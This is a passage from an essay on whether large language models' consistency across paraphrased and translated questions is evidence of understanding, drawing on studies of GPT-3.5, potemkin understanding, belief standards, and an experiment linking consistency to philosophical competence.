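Another gap in the premise is that it holds only for people who know that the two wordings are equivalent. The philosopher Gottlob Frege observed in 1892 that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but that someone can understand both names without knowing this. In his terms, the names have the same reference but different senses, which are ways of presenting the thing they refer to. Someone who answers differently about the morning star and the evening star may understand both questions perfectly but not know that both are about Venus.

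Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, designed a test to meet this condition. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase and translate questions itself, then compared its answers to the original and new versions. If the model can translate a question into German, it has at least matched the two versions, so different answers are harder to explain as a failure to match them.

The experiment used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves a little randomness, so every English question was run twice to measure how much the answers varied when the wording stayed the same. The questions covered simple facts and four standard benchmarks. Among the benchmarks, PAWS requires the model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, XNLI whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and COPA which of two causes or effects is more plausible. The table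 shows how often two answers agreed.

| Task | Right in original English | Same wording twice | English paraphrase | German | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic number from position in the periodic table | 37.8% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| Olympic downhill medallists | 37.6% | 88.9% | 61.5% | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| Writers' years of birth | 76.2% | 87.1% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |
| Company headquarters | 78.2% | 97.4% | 91.2% | 89.4% | 84.8% |
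| PAWS | 75.6% | 95.2% | 76.5% | 74.7% | 67.9% |
| XNLI | 43.7% | 96.0% | 56.3% | 51.2% | 82.8% |
| COPA | 84.4% | 96.8% | 85.2% | 88.8% | 86.0% |

Agreement was always lower between differently worded versions than between two runs of the same wording, so noise can't explain the differences. The figures are now of historical interest, since GPT-3.5 is far behind current models.

The most obvious objection is that GPT-3.5 may have written bad paraphrases. Ohmer and colleagues checked this in several ways:

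- **Human judgement:** Native speakers judged the translated and paraphrased instructions to be mostly correct.
- **Numbers:** GPT-3.5 translated 99.6% of the pairs of spelled-out numbers correctly into German, but it got only 45.2% of the German sums right, compared with 99.4% in English.
- **Quality scores:** An automatic score for translation quality had little relationship with consistency (correlations between −0.06 and 0.21). Keeping only the best translations changed consistency by less than 3 points.
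- **Reference translations:** Replacing the model's translations with those published with the benchmarks lowered consistency in six of seven cases.

These checks are convincing for the translations but weaker for the English paraphrases. The original XNLI instruction asks whether the first sentence "entails" the second, but GPT-3.5's paraphrase uses "supports", which is a looser relation. Answers agreed 64.0% of the time when only the instruction changed, compared with 86.7% when only the sentences changed. The faulty instruction is probably part of the reason for the 56.3% in the table, but it can't explain the low figure for German, where the instruction kept the stricter meaning. Strict grading also counted some matching answers in the factual tests as inconsistent. One published example is "Valeriy Borzov" and "Valeri Borzov", two spellings of the same sprinter's name.

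### Why consistent errors are stronger evidence

Ohmer and colleagues also separated the questions GPT-3.5 answered correctly from those it answered wrongly. The same wrong answer in two languages is better evidence of a shared representation than the same correct answer. If the model gives the right birth year for a writer in both English and Dutch, it may have learned the year once and used it in both languages, or it may have learned it separately from English and Dutch texts. If it gives the same wrong year in both, separate learning is less likely, because both sets of texts would have to contain the same mistake.

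GPT-3.5 was always more consistent when its original answer was right than when it was wrong, and this gap was larger across versions of a question than across repeated runs. The researchers conclude that the model worked out many answers separately for each version. In a further test, it did relatively better when the language matched the subject. For example, it was almost 4 points more accurate about Dutch writers when asked in Dutch than it was on average across languages.

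But their own figures also show that GPT-3.5 often gave the same wrong answer in English and German. On the downhill questions, its answers in the two languages agreed 76.9% of the time, although only 35.0% of the German answers were right. So at least 41.9% of the questions got the same wrong answer in both languages, which is about two-thirds of those it got wrong in English. By the reasoning above, this is evidence that the answers in both languages draw on something in common.

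A model may give consistent answers without understanding the question. GPT-3.5's wrong answers were usually other medallists, and a famous skier's name may be closely associated with the Olympics and a particular year in any language. BERT's repeated answer that Microsoft developed Yahoo! Messenger could have a similar cause. Consistent errors make it less likely that a model learned the answer separately for each version of the question, but the process shared across versions could use either the meaning of the whole question or just a few prominent words.

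Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on newer models, though several studies have compared answers across languages. *Found in Translation* (2025) extends such comparisons to open-ended questions that may not have a correct answer. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. The model's stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Of the stance changes caused by changing the language, 36.7% were reversals. For instance, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece in a dispute over Aegean islands when prompted in Greek, but supported Turkey when prompted in Turkish.

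*Same question, different history* (2026) analysed 75,896 answers from eleven models to questions about achievements that more than one nation claims. Only 4.6% of the answers left out every rival claim, but the language of the question affected which claim the model put forward. These results show that language still affects newer models' answers. They are weaker evidence about understanding than a wrong atomic number, because a model may understand the question in both languages but rely on different sources in each.

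### Consistent answers without understanding

Ohmer and colleagues acknowledge that their test can mainly provide evidence against understanding, since a perfectly consistent model could have learned each form separately. Psychologists call agreement between equivalent versions of a test parallel-forms reliability, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats sensitivity to wording as a failure of this reliability. Reliability doesn't show that a test measures the right thing, because even a bathroom scale stuck at 70 kg gives the same reading every time.

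A model that gives every question the same answer is consistent without understanding any of them, so consistency alone does not show understanding. Equal accuracy on originals and paraphrases is even weaker evidence. On the causal sentences that Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues tested, Pythia 12B was right 23.1% of the time on both the originals and the paraphrases, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

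A model can also look stable because of over-invariance, meaning that its answers change too little when the meaning of the input changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) altered the meaning of moral scenarios by changing a few words. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, and GPT-4's by 0.42. A score that rewards stability would favour GPT-4, even though the people were responding to a real change in meaning.

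In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block proposed another counterexample, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next line. It would behave like an intelligent person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence. A program much smaller than Block's machine could pass a paraphrase test by replacing every word with a standard synonym, then looking up the answer to the resulting question. If a ten-word question has three possible words in each position, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 wordings. The program can give them all the same answer with 20 replacement rules and one stored answer.

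One could object that the program shows understanding when it replaces one wording with another. That seems generous if it only swaps synonyms, but the objection gets stronger as the paraphrases become more varied. For example, the program has to use context to tell when "club" can replace "nightclub". A program that handled all such cases, including new ones, would need something much like a representation of meaning. How strongly consistency suggests understanding therefore depends on how varied the paraphrases are and whether a few simple rules could handle them, so a test that mostly swaps synonyms provides very little evidence.

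### Whether training destroys the evidence

Consistency training can also make paraphrase tests less informative. A model trained on the kind of paraphrase used in the test may pass because it understands better or because it has learned that style of rewording. Suppose that 90% of models that track meaning pass a test, but only 20% of those that don't. A model that tracks meaning is then 4.5 times as likely to pass as one that doesn't. If training on similar paraphrases raises the pass rates to 95% and 85%, it is only 1.1 times as likely to pass, so passing is almost no evidence that a model tracks meaning.

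Training can still produce the ability. People also learn through practice that two expressions are equivalent, and we don't usually consider their understanding fake because of it. Training may have made the model more likely to track meaning, but a test it has practised can no longer show whether it did. We need a test that a model would still tend to fail if it had learned only the style.

Testing a model on new kinds of rewording can help show whether its consistency comes from tracking meaning. If 90% of models that track meaning pass and only 30% of other models do, a pass triples the odds that a model tracks meaning. Rewording in a new style, such as legal language, is a stronger test than new sentences from the same paraphrase generator, and rewordings that require context or inference are even harder to handle with simple rules. Each test also needs small edits that change the meaning,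 to catch models that wrongly give the same answer.

The existing evidence shows partial transfer. The guard models that Pinneri and Louizos trained became more stable on unseen styles, but improved less than on ordinary paraphrases. Wahle found that training on specific types of paraphrase helps with related tasks. His models detected paraphrased plagiarism from Wikipedia with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for people, and plagiarism of scientific papers with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for people. Detecting plagiarism is a different task, but it still involves recognising paraphrases, and a model could be good at that and still answer two wordings of a question differently.

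Ohmer and colleagues' test could lose its value in the same way. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) has a model translate English questions into other languages, then trains it to bring its answers in each language closer to its combined answers across all of them. A high score on self-translated questions would be weak evidence about a model trained this way. Testing it on paraphrases within one language, or on questions in a language left out of the training, would be more informative.

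### Defining a concept and using it

Even perfect agreement across varied paraphrases shows only one part of understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested another part, whether models can use the concepts they define. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

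"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" explains why we trust exams to test people's understanding. An interpretation of a concept is a function that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, and only one interpretation is correct. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a small set of questions, called a keystone, can rule out every human misunderstanding. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can answer the keystone questions correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend.

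"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. The paper reports a 55% failure rate for classifying examples, but it doubles the actual error rate so that random guessing would give a failure rate of 100%. The models got about 27% of the classifications wrong.

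A paraphrase test could miss a model's failure to apply a concept it can define. A model might define a slant rhyme correctly in every wording of the question, misclassify the same pair of words in every wording, and get a perfect consistency score on both tasks.

The post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The objection is a good one, because the framework depends on a claim about how people misunderstand. It doesn't remove the practical finding that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use the concept. (The post also halves all three failure rates to undo the doubling, but only the classification rate had been doubled.)

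Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the model in a new conversation which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is as bad as guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 misclassified examples from people almost as often as GPT-4o did, so a model can be highly consistent and still be wrong about the concept.

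### Standards for beliefs

A different way to go beyond agreement between answers is to look inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for treating an internal state as something like a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it marks claims as true or false correctly in areas the model should know about.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts fit together logically, so that a claim and its negation don't both count as true.
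- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model draws on it when producing its answers.

Each standard is a matter of degree. Agreement across paraphrases is only a small part of one standard, coherence. An internal signal that marked every sentence as true would treat all paraphrases alike, but it would fail on negations because it would mark both a sentence and its negation as true. A signal that tracked how often people repeat a claim might be more coherent but still be wrong about common misconceptions.

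Herrmann and Levinstein examine models' internal states because the usual measures of human belief don't work well on models. To find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely, we can let them choose which event will win them a dollar if it happens. A model can't receive the dollar, and may not want it. However, researchers can change a model's internal state and see whether its answer changes, which directly tests the standard of use. Herrmann and Levinstein's remark that models don't plan over the long term is out of date, since agents now carry out tasks in many steps, which gives researchers more behaviour to study. But internal evidence still matters, because behaviour alone could never distinguish Block's machine from a thinking person.

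### Consistency as a measure of philosophical competence

Philosophical questions often have no agreed answer to check a model's answer against. Experts disagree about whether insects are conscious, but they can agree that a model shouldn't change its view when someone rewords the question. Caspar Oesterheld ran a preliminary experiment to see whether this kind of consistency correlates with competence.

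Oesterheld used LMCA, a dataset in which models rate arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. According to Epoch AI, it contains 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 ratings by experts. Oesterheld had models slightly reword 398 arguments and approved every rewording by hand. He then measured each model's competence by how well its ranking of arguments matched the experts', and its inconsistency by how much its average rating changed between wordings.

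Measuring that movement takes some care because the ratings are partly random. If x and y are the average ratings of the two wordings over n samples each, (x − y)² will usually be above zero even if wording has no effect. Oesterheld subtracts the amount that noise is expected to add:

(x − y)² − [Var(X) + Var(Y)]/n.

For example, with 20 samples per wording and a standard deviation of 0.1, noise adds 0.001 on average. He then divides by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. Without this step, models that give every argument nearly the same rating would look extremely consistent. He notes that the division also gives better scores to models that use extreme ratings, even if they are no less sensitive to wording.

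| What varied | Number tested | Correlation between inconsistency and error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 32 | 0.38 | 0.030 |
| The model, including one outlier | 33 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| The prompt and temperature, with GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| The prompt and temperature, with Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

More consistent models tended to be more competent, but the correlation was weak (0.38), with differences in consistency accounting for about 14% of the variation in competence. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. General capability could also improve both consistency and competence.

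The comparison between prompts is more useful because the model stays the same. Choosing prompts that make GPT-5 Nano more consistent also seems to make it slightly better at judging arguments. The measurements were noisy, which would weaken any real correlation, but the result for Claude Haiku 3 doesn't support the link, and only GPT-5 Nano shows a clear effect. The experiment also doesn't show the effect of training a model for consistency, since training can raise the consistency score in ways that a random choice of prompts would not.

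### What a score supports

Millière (2026) traces disputes about language models to much older disagreements about language and the mind. A paraphrase test can't resolve those disagreements, and the conclusions it can support depend on what we mean by understanding.

If understanding is the ability to respond correctly in a wide range of situations, it includes answering varied paraphrases correctly and changing the answer when the meaning changes. High all-correct accuracy, together with good results on minimal edits, therefore supports a claim of understanding for the kinds of question and rewording tested. A low score shows that the ability is narrower than results on the original wordings suggested, but not that it is absent.

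If understanding means grasping a concept as people do, a consistency score is weak evidence for or against it without a human baseline. A model should not be marked down for inconsistency where people are also inconsistent, or credited for keeping the same answer where people rightly change theirs.

For those who think understanding depends on the process behind an answer, consistency is only indirect evidence of understanding. A high consistency score makes it less likely that the model has learned each wording separately, especially when its errors are consistent too. It can't show that the model uses one stable representation, because answers can be stable even when internal effects are not. Showing that would require tests of the kind Herrmann and Levinstein propose.

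Some philosophers and linguists hold that words have meaning only through a connection to the world, such as perception or action. On their view, a model trained only on text could answer every paraphrase identically without understanding any of them, so even a perfect consistency score would not be evidence of understanding.

The most practical view is that we should credit a system with understanding when doing so helps us predict what it will do. A consistency score is directly relevant because it measures how well a model's answer to one wording predicts its answer to another. But if a model always says "no", that simple rule predicts its answers just as well as crediting it with understanding would. The score supports crediting a model with understanding only when no such rule predicts its answers equally well.
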